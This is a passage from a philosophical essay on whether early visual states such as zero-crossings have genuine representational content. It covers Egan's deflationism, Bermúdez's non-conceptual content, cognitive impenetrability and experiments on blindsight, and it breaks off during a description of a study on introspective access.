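The way scientists talk can't settle the matter, because McDowell agrees that they have to talk this way. Chemists call some molecules hydrophobic, or water-fearing, and would find it hard to give up the word, though molecules don't feel fear. Burge's argument is better than an appeal to usage because it concerns how Marr's theory sorts states. But Noam Chomsky reads Marr differently. He holds that "representation" in the theory does not mean representation *of* anything, and that talk of content belongs only to the informal presentation. He thinks it is meaningless to ask whether a frog's visual state represents a fly or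 a moving dot. Egan, who discusses Chomsky's view at length in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2013), replies that if a representation need not represent anything, every state that mediates between input and behaviour in an intelligent system will count as one.

Dennett's more general reply to McDowell is that the distinction between as-if and genuine content is poorly motivated. In Searle's example of water flowing downhill, we can say that the water wants to reach the bottom, but this doesn't help us predict anything we couldn't predict from gravity and the slope, and when a puddle forms halfway down we learn nothing by calling it a mistake. By contrast, if we say that the visual system takes converging lines as a sign of distance, we can predict which drawings will mislead people, in which direction, and what would happen if someone removed the lines. Attributing content to the visual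 system therefore helps us make predictions, identify errors and say what would have happened otherwise, which is most of what anyone wanted from content.

Ludwig and Munroe reject Dennett's view as circular. Treating something as if it had beliefs means taking what Dennett calls the intentional stance, and only an agent that already has intentional states can take a stance. So they think the stance cannot explain what it is to have such states. This is a good objection to defining content in terms of the stance, but it does not identify anything the visual system lacks. McDowell's answer is that the visual system's states mean nothing to the system itself, which brings back the question of whether content needs a subject.

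### Egan on numbers and edges

Egan keeps one kind of content inside the theory of vision and moves the rest outside it. She starts with an adding machine. A device computes addition if we can map its physical states onto numbers so that going into the states for *n* and *m* always causes it to go into the state for *n* + *m*. To say that it computes a function is just to say that its inputs represent the function's arguments and its outputs represent the values. Egan calls this mathematical content.

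On Egan's account, the states of the filter in the eight-pixel example represent numbers, namely the eight light intensities and their second differences. The theory defines the filter by the function it computes. If the same filter were part of the auditory system, the eight numbers might be the loudness of a sound at successive moments, and the change of sign would mark the moment when the sound was growing fastest, but the mathematical content would be the same.

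Her other example is reaching for an object. In a theory by Reza Shadmehr and Steven Wise, the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target to find how far the hand must move:

$$X_t - X_{ee} = X_{dv}.$$

Subtracting the hand's position, (2, 1), from the target's, (5, 5), gives (3, 4). A sailor who knows where her ship and a buried treasure lie relative to her home port can find her course by the same subtraction. So the mathematics does not by itself explain how anyone grasps a cup or sees a door.

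To explain how the filter helps someone see, the theorist must add facts about the environment, such as the fact behind Marr and Hildreth's spatial coincidence assumption. Egan counts these facts as part of the theory proper, along with the mathematics and the account of how the mechanism carries it out. She thinks these are, strictly speaking, enough to explain what the filter contributes. When the theorist then says that a state represents an edge, she connects the mathematics with the ability she set out to explain. Egan calls this an "intentional gloss" and the contents it assigns cognitive contents.

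Mathematical and cognitive content can go wrong separately. Suppose a shadow produces the ramp of light. The filter does its arithmetic correctly, but if we have glossed its output as "edge", meaning the boundary of a surface, the output misrepresents the shadow. If the light is uniform and faulty receptors produce the ramp, the arithmetic is still correct for the numbers the filter receives, but even the gloss "the light changes here" is false. If the filter itself breaks and gives 10 at the fifth pixel instead of −10, the sign changes between the fifth and sixth pixels, one place too far to the right, and the mathematical content is wrong.

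The gloss is not arbitrary, because Egan requires that the system use the state in a way that helps with the task. But she thinks that causes, evolutionary history and resemblance always leave several candidates, and that the theorist chooses among them for convenience. If the causes of a state are too varied, the theorist may say only that it represents a discontinuity in the image. Egan treats the frog's visual state in the same way. It might represent a fly, food, a small dark moving thing or a stage in the life of a fly, and she calls the search for the one correct answer "something of a fool's errand".

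Egan illustrates the role of convenience with a story adapted from Gabriel Segal. A visual mechanism called Visua tracks edges on Earth. On another planet, where light behaves differently, a physical duplicate tracks shadows, and this helps its owner to see. A textbook writer who wants to sell one edition on both planets says that the mechanism represents "edgedows", a category that includes edges and shadows. The new category is as scientifically respectable as "edge", but readers on Earth find the book harder to use. Egan concludes that "edge" was used to serve their local interests.

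A literalist could object that one fact often has several true descriptions. Our interests determine whether we say that a horse is eating fruit or that it is eating apples, but they don't determine what it eats. Egan has a good answer, because whether an *error* has occurred depends on the description. A state that responds to a shadow on Earth is wrong if it represents an edge and right if it represents an edgedow. So the literalist needs something other than our interests to choose between these descriptions. Proper function is the obvious candidate, but it isn't clear whether the function of early vision is to find edges or only to mark changes of light.

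Egan's position supports Bermúdez less than her place in the encyclopedia's list suggests. He wants a zero-crossing to represent something about light or surfaces, but the content she builds into the theory is about numbers. She says even this mathematical content has a pragmatic rationale, since theorists choose functions they already understand.

Egan has since extended the view in a book, *Deflating Mental Representation* (2025). Her *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation* gives its main claims: calling a state a representation does not presuppose a special relation between the state and what it is about, the same kind of state could have had a different content or none, and attributing content always has a pragmatic side. Orlandi (2026), in *Frances Egan’s Deflating Mental Representation*, describes the view as an alternative to both realism about mental representation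 and fictionalism, which treats representation as a useful fiction.

According to Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Egan's book treats neuroscience, everyday talk of beliefs and perception in the same way. It therefore gives up McDowell's contrast, because he thinks the frog's content is literal, while Egan denies a substantive representation relation even in perception. Mace and Roskies call her realism about vehicles and her pragmatism about content "uneasy bedfellows". There is some reason for unease, because neuroscientists often decide which patterns of firing count as a single vehicle by finding out what the patterns carry information about. If our interests determine the content, they may also determine what counts as a vehicle. Egan can reply that we can already tell which of a mechanism's states to group together from the function it computes.

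### Does the visual system draw inferences?

Many theories of vision attribute both representations and reasoning to the visual system. Emmert's law, for example, says that an object's perceived size is proportional to its perceived distance multiplied by the angle it takes up at the eye. If two bars take up the same angle and one looks twice as far away, it should look twice as long. This helps explain the Ponzo illusion, in which two equal bars lie across a drawing of receding railway tracks and the upper one looks longer. On a literal reading, the visual system knows the law, is wrong about the distance, and so infers the wrong length.

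Ludwig and Munroe argue that nothing in the visual system could draw this inference, because an inference requires a subject that takes the premises to support the conclusion. The subject can't be the perceiver, since she may be a child who has never heard of visual angles, so it would have to be a smaller agent inside her. But an agent with beliefs must also have preferences for its beliefs to serve, and it makes no more sense to attribute preferences to a visual module than to a lung. The agent would also need the concepts of angle, distance and multiplication, and to have them it must be able to use them outside a single task.

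Ludwig and Munroe add that even if such an agent existed, it would not explain cognition. Either its reasoning depends on an endless series of further agents inside it, or at some level the work is done without inference. If that is possible at some level, they ask why it should not be possible at the first level below the person. Dennett had proposed that the agents get stupider at each level until a mere mechanism can do their job, but Ludwig and Munroe answer that even a stupid agent must have beliefs, preferences and concepts to infer anything.

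The argument about concepts works against literal inference as Ludwig and Munroe understand it, but not against Bermúdez, who attributes only non-conceptual content to subpersonal states. The argument from regress is weaker, because a process can involve inference at one level even though the parts that carry it out do not infer, just as a heart pumps although no single molecule in it does. Ludwig and Munroe also say that the only support for an inaccessible inference is that it would help to explain what the person can do. Here inaccessibility matters as a lack of evidence, because a person can tell us about some of her inferences and a module cannot. But scientists accept many things only because they explain something else, so the lack of other evidence is a reason for caution and does not show that the inferences are impossible.

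Ludwig and Munroe also reject literal representation in early vision. William Ramsey proposes that an internal structure represents whatever it matches in the way a map matches a city. Ludwig and Munroe object that the cars in one row of a car park may match the cars in the next row without representing them. A map represents a city because somebody uses it, and they find no such user in the visual system. Ramsey answers that the system itself exploits the match to solve problems. They reply that "exploits" then means only that the structure helps to cause a suitable experience. A teleological theorist would deny this, since a structure can also have the function of matching something and can fail to perform that function.

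They suggest calling such processes "ratiomorphic" rather than literally inferential. A process is ratiomorphic if its causal structure matches a piece of reasoning that would lead from its input to a useful result. This explains why it helps to think of vision as reasoning. Emmert's law predicts that misleading cues to distance will make people misjudge size, as they do in the distorted room that Adelbert Ames designed. On this account, the prediction succeeds because the structures match, and no state needs to have content.

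Some who treat talk of content below the level of the person as only a manner of speaking compare assigning contents to states with assigning numbers to masses, which helps us keep track of how the masses are related. But their opponents can use the same comparison. A stone's mass is 2 in kilograms and 2,000 in grams, yet the stone really has a mass. A visual state might likewise really have a content, even if we have some freedom in how we specify it.

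### What could count as evidence?

Most of the evidence that scientists use is neutral between literal and as-if content. Egan observes that interpreters of Marr disagree about what kind of content his theory ascribes, but agree that theorists look at an organism's behaviour, normal environment and characteristic errors. This evidence helps to establish *which* content to ascribe. When researchers found that the frog's eye reacts to any moving speck, everyone who had described the content as "bug" had a reason to stop, whether they had meant it literally or not.

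Some findings could count against Egan's claim that talk of edges is only a gloss. Suppose two species have visual filters that compute different functions, but both filters respond to the same shadows as if they were boundaries, and later stages of vision correct the error in the same way. Saying that both filters represent edges would then capture a pattern that the two mathematical descriptions leave out. Egan could answer that the pattern comes from the task of seeing, which both species share, but she would have to show that this task explains the details of the correction.

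Correction is also relevant to whether errors exist apart from our interests. Suppose an experimenter altered the output of one channel. If later stages merely passed the altered value along, we could call the result either an error or a change. If they compared it with the other channels and restored the original value, the system itself would be correcting the alteration, which would be a better reason to think that its states can be wrong by a standard we did not supply. This would not be conclusive, since a thermostat also restores a value, and a literalist would still have to explain why the visual system is different.

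None of these results would persuade McDowell, because they all concern parts of an animal, and he thinks only the whole animal can have literal content. Ludwig and Munroe's criterion is more open to evidence. They deny that modules have content partly because modules, like trees, do not pursue goals flexibly in light of how they represent their surroundings. Nothing known about early vision suggests it pursues goals in this way, so by their standard the evidence currently favours as-if content.

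## Can a state cut off from belief and reasoning still have content?

Bermúdez seems to give two answers. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he and Cahen say that early vision's content is *non-conceptual* because early vision is isolated from belief. Concepts belong to a network of general inference, and early visual states are outside it. But under his 1998 conditions, a state has content only if it is integrated with the creature's other states. An early visual state, such as a zero-crossing, that is isolated enough to have non-conceptual content may therefore be too isolated to have any content.

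Three claims produce the conflict:

1. A state has content only if it can interact with the creature's other representations and with its motivations.
2. Zero-crossings do not interact directly with beliefs or desires.
3. Zero-crossings have content.

These claims are inconsistent only if the interaction in the first has to be direct and involve beliefs or desires. Bermúdez can't easily give up the second claim, which is his reason for calling the content non-conceptual, or the third, which is the view he is defending, so he has to weaken the first.

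He could try to do this by separating two directions of isolation. Müller (2005), in *There must be encapsulated nonconceptual content in vision*, sets out Fodor's account of a perceptual module, a specialised system that processes one kind of input. The module can't draw on the person's beliefs, which is why the Müller-Lyer illusion persists. The rest of the mind receives only the module's final output, so it can't use the intermediate states. If zero-crossings were isolated only in the first direction, they could still affect beliefs directly, and that might be enough integration. But they are intermediate states, so they are isolated in both directions.

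### Is integration within vision enough?

Bermúdez could instead say that a state is integrated if it interacts with other states inside the visual system. Zero-crossings do this, since later stages compare crossings from several channels. But the condition might then exclude almost nothing.

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a useful test case. Knoll (2015), in *The Explanatory Role of Intentional Content in Cognitive Science*, describes how this single cell gets around a U-shaped barrier to reach sugar. Food molecules make nearby patches of its membrane pulse faster, which draws the cell towards them, while light and salt slow the pulsing. The mould also avoids the slime it leaves behind, so once it has explored the bottom of the U, it moves up and out, even though the pull of the sugar is weaker in that direction. Its movement depends on how its responses to sugar and slime interact.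 If any interaction between internal states counts as integration, the mould's states are integrated. Knoll sees no need to credit the mould with content, and Bermúdez should probably agree, given his principle of parsimony.

Bermúdez could answer that a state has to interact with other *representations*, and that the mould has none. But this makes the condition circular within vision. A crossing in the narrow channel is integrated with one in the wide channel only if the second crossing is a representation, which depends on whether it is integrated with the first.

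He can avoid the circularity by starting from states that already meet his conditions, such as a perceiver's view of a door frame and her desire to go through it. An earlier state would then count as integrated if it interacts with other states to help produce these. The mould fails this test because it has no such states. A simple reflex fails it too. The response of a single light receptor may pass, however, so whether it has content would depend on the other conditions.

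Weakening the integration requirement removes the contradiction, but it moves Bermúdez towards McDowell's view that only the whole animal has literal content. Bermúdez introduced integration to show why a representation can affect behaviour in many different circumstances. In the weakened version, a zero-crossing gets that flexibility from the later states it contributes to. Bermúdez can still insist that the parts have content as well.

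### Is impenetrable content the same as non-conceptual content?

Philosophers and psychologists call a mental state "cognitively impenetrable" if it is isolated from what a person believes, wants and feels. Toribio, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, defines the term for the states that early vision produces. These states are impenetrable if the laws of nature prevent differences in belief, desire or emotion from giving two people early visual states with different contents when they see and attend to the same thing under the same conditions.

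The definition allows for the effects of attention. Someone who believes that it is time to turn off the oven may look at the clock, but her belief affects only where she looks, not what she sees there. Toribio also excludes effects that have nothing to do with what the belief is about. In Fiona Macpherson's example, a person believes that she has an important exam today, becomes anxious, and sees flashing lights. The belief causes the flashes, but its content has no rational connection with them.

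In *The Phenomenal Content of Experience*, Raftopoulos and Müller claim that impenetrable processing is necessary and sufficient for non-conceptual content. They argue that if concepts influenced every stage of vision, no content would be non-conceptual, and that if some stage extracts information from the scene without any influence from concepts, that information is non-conceptual content.

Raftopoulos and Müller support the existence of such a stage with measurements of brain activity. Signals reach the first area of the visual cortex about 40 milliseconds after a scene appears. At about 100 milliseconds, words and meaningless strings of consonants activate the same areas. The responses begin to differ at about 150 milliseconds, and the brain registers a word's meaning only at about 250 milliseconds. Attention to a place has an effect earlier, at 70 to 90 milliseconds, but they argue that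 it determines which place the visual system processes more strongly, not what it detects there.

These timings show that the meaning of a stimulus takes effect late. They are weaker evidence that prior knowledge doesn't affect the early stages, because a person can already have an expectation when the stimulus arrives. Raftopoulos and Müller reply that an expectation affects early vision only by directing attention, though they say their conclusions are open to revision. Toribio mentions that early and late vision may be less separate on the predictive coding hypothesis.

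Bermúdez held that Marr's three-dimensional models of objects have non-conceptual content. Raftopoulos and Müller disagree, because they think that constructing such a model requires stored knowledge of objects. By their criterion, the last stage in Marr's account to have non-conceptual content is the "2½-D sketch", a description of how visible surfaces lie relative to the viewer.

Raftopoulos and Müller also criticise his treatment of zero-crossings. In 1995 he said that subpersonal states have non-conceptual content because the concepts needed to specify it are so obscure. Raftopoulos and Müller imagine a future civilisation whose language has words for these concepts. They ask whether its members' zero-crossings would then have conceptual content, even in people who had never learned the words. They think it is better to say that the content is non-conceptual because encapsulated processing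 produced it.

This is a good objection to what he said in 1995, but not to his definition, because the members of the future civilisation would not *need* the concepts to be in these states, just as we don't. Raftopoulos and Müller are right, though, that a person's lack of awareness does not show that content is non-conceptual, because her concepts might influence a process without her noticing.

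They doubt that zero-crossings represent anything, because they think zero-crossings are processes that compute changes in light intensity and so belong to what they call sensation, the stage before perception. But such a process can leave behind a state that registers the result. Bermúdez thinks this state has content, and calling the stage "sensation" doesn't settle whether he is right.

### Ducks, rabbits and a grey banana

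Toribio argues that impenetrability is neither necessary nor sufficient for non-conceptual content. She considers the claim on both the state view and the content view.

Toribio says that, on the state view, the claim that impenetrable states are non-conceptual confuses a causal question with a constitutive one. Impenetrability means that concepts do not causally affect the state, but it might still count as a certain kind of state only if the subject has certain concepts. Similarly, a signature may bind someone to a contract only if she is an adult, even though her age does not affect how she signs. Toribio's example is a visual experience that entitles the perceiver to a belief, which perhaps it can do only if she has the concepts that specify what she sees. Those concepts would then be necessary for the experience even if they never altered it.

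This objection does not work for zero-crossings. Toribio is discussing the 2½-D sketch, whose contents she takes to be conscious for the sake of argument, and she suggests that the content of earlier stages is plausibly subpersonal. A zero-crossing does not give the perceiver a reason to believe anything, so the perceiver does not need concepts for that purpose. If her concepts also have no causal effect on the zero-crossing, it is hard to see why she would need them at all. So isolation seems to be a good reason to call a zero-crossing's content non-conceptual, if it has any.

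The claim that impenetrability is *necessary* for non-conceptual content has a different problem. Tye discusses the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit. Someone's concept of a rabbit may influence how her visual system divides the drawing into parts, but Tye thinks this doesn't make the concept part of the content of her experience. A person without the concept could see the drawing divided up in the same way, and her experience would have the same content. That content would be non-conceptual, even though a concept had influenced how the first person saw the drawing.

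Macpherson's example is a grey banana that looks yellowish to someone who knows that bananas are yellow. A person who has never heard of bananas could see the same faint yellow on something else. So seeing that colour doesn't require the concept of a banana, even if the concept caused the first person to see it.

In 2013 Raftopoulos replied to Tye's example by appealing to attention. What a person knows may determine which part of the drawing she attends to, but this happens before early vision begins, so it influences early vision only indirectly. The reply is plausible for the duck-rabbit, because looking at different parts of the drawing may favour different interpretations, but less plausible for the banana, where two people could attend to the same grey surface. Raftopoulos could say that the yellow appears only in late vision, after the person has recognised the banana. But then late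 vision would produce a content that a person can have without the concept of a banana, which is what the example was meant to show. A better reply is that the association between bananas and yellow may be stored within the visual system. If so, the person's beliefs do not change the colour she sees, and the example involves no penetration.

Toribio has two further objections to the appeal to attention. First, knowing whether someone needs a concept to be in a state does not show whether her concepts influence that state directly or indirectly. Second, if concepts exert influence only through attention before early vision or recognition after it, then late vision takes over the products of early vision at once. This casts doubt on Raftopoulos's claim that we are conscious of those products. The second objection matters less for zero-crossings, since nobody in this debate claims that we are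 conscious of them.

On the content view, Raftopoulos takes conceptual content to consist of modes of presentation, which are ways of thinking of an object or property. Toribio answers that perception might have content of this kind too. David Chalmers, for example, suggests that the way a shade of red appears to someone might be part of both her experience and a belief that endorses it. This could be true even if her beliefs never influenced the experience. Conversely, an experience might have a different kind of content from a belief and still vary with the perceiver's concepts.

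Toribio concludes that the claim is true only if "non-conceptual" just means "cognitively impenetrable", in which case it is trivial. Raftopoulos and Müller do at one point define non-conceptual content as what we can retrieve from a scene through encapsulated processes. This definition is usable, but it gives no new reason to think that an encapsulated state represents anything.

### Unconscious processing of meaning

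What is true of early vision may not be true of other subpersonal processing. In *Los límites explicativos del contenido no conceptual*, Destéfano (2013) argues that some language processing requires conceptual content. Her evidence comes from semantic priming, in which one word affects how people respond to another related in meaning. For example, people recognise "doctor" as a word more quickly after seeing "nurse".

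In an experiment published in 1996, Greenwald, Draine and Abrams showed participants a word too briefly for them to see it consciously, then asked them to judge whether a second word was pleasant. As Destéfano describes the results, "kill" made "bomb" seem unpleasant, while "victory" made it seem pleasant. The participants could not give reasons for their judgements.

Destéfano argues by elimination that, of the contents in language processing, only information about the words' meanings could explain this. Information about letters or sounds can't, because "kill" and "bomb" do not share the relevant ones. Grammatical information can't either, because "victory" and "bomb" are both nouns, but so is "table", and experiments have not found that "victory" primes "table". She also rejects information about how to pronounce the words and about their stress and intonation.

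Destéfano points out that Bermúdez is inconsistent about whether that information is conceptual. In 1995 Bermúdez allowed that we may have to attribute conceptual content at the subpersonal level if theories of language comprehension appeal to mechanisms sensitive to the meanings of words. Later he wrote that subpersonal systems could have only non-conceptual content.

His earlier view is better. Someone who had no concept of killing could not have learned what "kill" means, so the word could not affect her through its meaning. If she needs the concept to be in the state that produces the priming, then the content of that state is conceptual by Bermúdez's own definition. The word "kill" might instead merely trigger an unpleasant feeling, without the visual or linguistic system representing killing. This is a reasonable explanation for judgements of pleasantness, but it doesn't explain as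 easily why "nurse" helps people recognise "doctor".

Destéfano goes further in thinking that the concepts a *person* has are irrelevant to whether a subpersonal state has conceptual content. She suggests that the language system might have concepts such as *equine*. Kevin Connolly also holds that subpersonal processing uses concepts. Whether they are right depends partly on what we mean by a concept. If a concept must be something its possessor can recombine with others in reasoning, an element that works only inside one system is not a concept. On a more permissive definition, the visual system could have a concept of a zero-crossing, but the perceiver would still lack it. The dispute would then be about how to classify the content of isolated states, not whether they have any.

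### Müller's argument from learning to see

Müller (2005) argues more directly that isolated states have content. He asks how an infant could learn to see anything. Light produces signals in her eyes, but the signals do not come with an explanation of what they are about. If she could interpret them only through further symbols, she would have to interpret those symbols too. This is called the grounding problem.

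Müller illustrates this with Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows instructions for manipulating Chinese symbols and never learns what they mean. Connecting the room to a camera would not help, because the man would only receive more symbols. Müller thinks an infant would be in the same position if her visual system delivered only coded signals.

Since people learn to see, something must solve this problem. Müller proposes that three things are innate: a will to learn about an outside world, an awareness of which sense each input comes from, and structures that let the infant identify an object and identify it again later. He argues only for the third. The visual system has to deliver something in which edges and areas already appear as edges and areas, like the picture on a badly tuned television. The infant has to be able to distinguish objects in it, but she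 does not need to know what they are.

Müller argues that the content of this system is non-conceptual, because an infant can't use concepts she has yet to acquire. He also says that this content has correctness conditions, since it represents the world as being a certain way. He calls whether anyone can introspect it "irrelevant for the present purposes", although he thinks the evidence suggests that nobody can. If his argument works, an accessibility requirement on content gets the order wrong, because the infant could not come to report or reason about objects unless her visual system already represented them.

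The argument may show that some structure must be innate, but innate structure need not be encapsulated. Fodor himself pointed out that a perfectly general learning mechanism could contain a great deal of innate knowledge. Müller accepts that the visual system might later become open to the person's knowledge, so he claims only that it is encapsulated at first.

It is also unclear how much structure has to be innate. Image-recognition networks typically develop edge detectors during training, although nobody builds these in. Müller could reply that the designers of many such networks do build in information about which pixels are neighbours, and that this is the kind of spatial structure he means. But building in that information is much less than building in a system that already identifies objects.

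The television comparison has a more serious problem. A blurred picture is more useful than a code to a viewer *who can already see*, but nobody inside the infant's head is watching the picture. Later stages of processing receive patterns of nerve signals whether or not these are laid out like an image. If an arrangement of signals can represent edges without a viewer, this must be because of what caused it or how later stages use it. Müller's argument needs an account of that kind, such as the one Bermúdez tries to give, but does not include one.

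### Does content explain anything in an isolated process?

Bermúdez attributes content to a state when we need it to explain what a creature does. Knoll argues that we never need to attribute content to states in highly encapsulated processes. A sheet of white paper lying half in shadow looks uniformly white, even though its two halves send different amounts of light to the eye. Burge explains this by a rule that early vision follows. Early vision treats sharp changes in light as changes in the surface and gradual changes as changes in the lighting, because those are their usual causes. Burge thinks this explanation requires states that can be correct or incorrect.

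Knoll answers that we can explain this visual process without appealing to correctness. The visual system puts sharp changes in one class and gradual changes in another. In normal surroundings, sharp changes tend to coincide with differences in surfaces, and gradual changes with differences in lighting. These two facts explain how the process works and why it usually succeeds, so saying that its states *represent* surfaces and lighting would add nothing.

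He gives the same treatment to theories on which vision weighs hypotheses about the lighting. In such a theory, the visual system multiplies how common a kind of light is by how likely that light would be to produce the signals now coming from the eye. Knoll imagines doing this with tubes of water. Suppose the tubes for white light and for a rare violet light each start with 0.9 units, which stands for how well that light fits the signals. A spring-loaded gate then lets water out, leaving 90% in the white tube and 1% in the violet tube, to match how common each light is:

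$$0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81 \qquad\qquad 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.009$$

The white tube ends up with far more water, so the device settles on white light. It has carried out the calculation that the theory describes, but nobody would say that the water believes anything about the lighting. The same could be true if the device learned, for example if repeated exposure to a certain light stiffened the spring on that light's tube.

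An analyst estimating an object's colour from a satellite photograph may change her mind about the lighting when she learns that the local soil is red, or that the area is often cloudy. She might learn this from a map, a colleague or a newspaper, and almost any other belief could be relevant. We can't group these occasions by the light or sound that reaches her, only by what she learns about the lighting, so here we do need content. Knoll's test thus resembles Stich's test of inferential integration, except that Stich used his to identify beliefs.

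Knoll does not conclude that encapsulated states lack content, because a state's content might explain nothing in one process but help to explain another, such as object recognition. It is harder for Bermúdez to be this cautious. If Knoll is right about early vision, Bermúdez's own principle of parsimony counts against attributing content to it.

Knoll's description can also explain mistakes, though one could object that it leaves them out. If someone projected sharp-edged stripes of shadow onto a white horse, the visual system might treat them as markings on its coat. The system would be sorting a sharp change in the usual way, but in this case the change would come from the lighting. This explains why the person is wrong about the horse without saying that any earlier state was wrong.

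Knoll argues that when teleological theorists such as Millikan speak of content, they are only recording facts about a state's function, and that those facts already provide the whole explanation. A better reply is that if having a certain content consists in having a certain function, then an explanation in terms of the function is also an explanation in terms of content. Similarly, we can explain why ice floats by describing how H₂O molecules arrange themselves, and water is still relevant to the explanation. Knoll allows that a teleological theory of content may be true, so his argument is strongest against someone who thinks that content is something beyond a state's function and its relations to the world. Bermúdez can avoid the argument if he accepts such a theory, but he would then have to show that explanations of early vision depend on what its states are *for*, and not only on what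 they usually correlate with.

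## What do experiments show about visual information that people cannot report?

People can use visual information that they sincerely say they don't have. Some patients with brain damage can point to lights they say they cannot see, and a pattern that looks plain grey to a healthy person can change how the next pattern looks to her. These findings count against the idea that a state must be reportable to represent anything. But most of them concern information that someone fails to access on a particular occasion, whereas nobody can ever access a zero-crossing.

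### Guessing in a blind field

People with damage to the primary visual cortex (V1) on one side of the brain report being blind in the opposite half of the visual field. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues tested one such patient, DB, in 1974, and *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes the results. DB was first asked to move his eyes to where he guessed a light had flashed, and his eye movements matched the light's position only weakly. When he reached for it with a finger, the match was very clear, especially for larger lights. He could also distinguish an X from an O, and a horizontal line from a vertical one, at well above chance. Weiskrantz called this ability blindsight.

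GY, the patient researchers have studied most, lost nearly all of V1 in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at age eight. He says he has lost all vision to his right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet under some conditions he can tell almost without error which way something is moving there. In a 1997 experiment by Kentridge and colleagues, a black disc flashed three times during one of two 600-millisecond intervals, and GY had to say which. He did this very well without reporting that he was aware of the disc.

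GY does say "first" or "vertical", and he is usually right, but he takes himself to be guessing. So he has a kind of report access without knowing it. His access for reasoning seems poorer. In a test that *The nature of blindsight* describes, GY had to give the opposite of what a stimulus showed, for example "right" for an arrow pointing left. He did the ordinary version of the task successfully but performed at chance on the reversed one. Someone who could reason with the information would only have to swap the answers. (If the arrow had simply forced the ordinary answer out of him, he would have scored *below* chance. Perhaps the pull of the arrow and his attempt to reverse it cancelled out.)

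Bermúdez and Macpherson credit such patients with perceptual states that have non-conceptual content. But guessing above chance only requires sensitivity, meaning a state that varies with the stimulus and influences the answer. Wrong guesses don't prove more than sensitivity either. If GY says "horizontal" when the line is vertical, his visual system may have got the orientation wrong, or it may have got it right but had too little influence on his answer.

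DB's performance is better evidence of content, because at someone's request he could use the position of a light to direct his finger and, less well, his eyes. No single reflex explains this. By Bermúdez's conditions, this is a reason to think that something in DB represented the light's position. GY's failure on the reversed task shows how limited this flexibility can be.

### Could the patients be seeing after all?

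All this assumes that the patients are not conscious of what they discriminate. Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021) that they are. He thinks their experience is so poor, and so unlike normal sight, that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

The argument comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can detect something from how readily she says that she has detected it. Suppose a patient's damaged visual system produces a signal that varies in strength from trial to trial. It averages 0 when there is no stimulus and 2 when there is one, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If he says "I saw something" only when the signal exceeds 4, he will say so in about 2% of the trials with a stimulus. Now make him choose which of two intervals contained the stimulus. He no longer needs a threshold, because he can pick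 the interval with the stronger signal. The difference between the two signals averages 2 and has a standard deviation of √2, so he will be right with probability

$$\Phi\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.92,$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations above its mean. These numbers are invented, but they show that a very cautious patient could choose correctly 92% of the time while almost always denying that he saw anything.

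In 1898, long before the debate about blindsight, Boris Sidis found that people could guess the identity of stimuli they said they could not see. He inferred that each of us has a "secondary subwaking self" that perceives them. Later critics answered that his subjects had seen the stimuli faintly. Phillips and Block call this worry the "problem of the criterion" and say that it also affects many studies of patients.

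Some results from patients support Phillips. When Stoerig and Barth asked GY whether he was *aware* of a stimulus instead of whether he *saw* it, his blind field almost disappeared. *Seeing without Seeing?* (Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues, 2008) reports typical blindsight results from a patient called GR, followed by a third experiment suggesting that her vision was degraded but conscious.

However, the model leaves open whether a signal below the threshold is conscious. In *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, Michel and Lau distinguish a *response criterion*, which determines when someone reports seeing something, from a *perceptual criterion*, which determines when a signal produces an experience. Cells that respond to elephants presumably fire occasionally when no elephant is present, but we don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. If blindsight patients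 have an unusually high perceptual criterion, they are right to say that they saw nothing, and the same calculation explains why they guess so well.

### Equal performance, unequal awareness

The strongest reply to Phillips comes from an experiment with GY that Persaud and colleagues published in 2011. They showed weaker stimuli on his good side so that he discriminated equally well on both sides. He still reported awareness in 43% of trials on the good side and only 3% on the blind side. He was just as willing to bet on his answers for the blind side, so he was not generally more cautious there. But his high bets matched his correct answers less well on that side. He apparently knew that he was good at the task without knowing which answers were right.

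Phillips replies that GY might apply different thresholds to experiences that differ so much in kind. That is possible, but GY had lived with his condition for years and taken part in many such experiments. Michel and Lau point out that people who use sensory substitution devices, which convey visual information through another sense, learn to use very unfamiliar experiences. If GY's only problem had been unfamiliarity with what he saw, he should have become better at judging his own performance.

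Another dispute concerns how well GY detects stimuli when he has to answer yes or no. Signal detection theory predicts this from how well he chooses between two alternatives. The prediction was accurate for his good field and for moving stimuli in his blind field, but he did worse than predicted with static stimuli there. Phillips thinks GY's threshold for these static stimuli may be unstable, which would make his yes-or-no answers less reliable without affecting his choices between alternatives. To explain why only this threshold would be unstable, Michel and Lau suggest that GY has trouble setting it because he is not conscious of the static stimuli, whereas he is sometimes conscious of motion. Another possible explanation is that he has more experience of using motion in daily life, but Michel and Lau know of no evidence that he does.

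Michel and Lau also argue that a patient might be aware that *something* is there without being aware of the feature he has to identify. This seems right to me. A vague feeling that something has appeared cannot explain how DB distinguishes an X from an O. Michel and Lau cite a patient called SL, whom Mazzi, Bagattini and Savazzi (2016), in *Blind-Sight vs. Degraded-Sight*, asked to discriminate features such as colour and motion. By their account, she reported awareness more than half the time, even though she was at chance in four of five tasks. So a report of awareness is not always a report of awareness of the relevant feature.

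The evidence therefore suggests that GY can discriminate more than he is aware of, but it does not show that he has no experience at all. Phillips's objection matters more for theories of consciousness than for theories of content, because he and his critics agree that the information is in the patient's visual system. If Phillips is right, blindsight is not an example of content without consciousness, but there could still be other examples.

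### Betting on what you hardly saw

Similar disagreements arise about healthy people. Peters and Lau (2015), in *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes*, tested nine observers with a method that depends little on how cautious they are. Each trial had two intervals, one of which contained a faint striped patch, tilted left or right, with patterned masks before and after it. The other contained only the masks. Observers had to state a tilt for both intervals and choose which answer they trusted more, although one answer had to be a pure guess.

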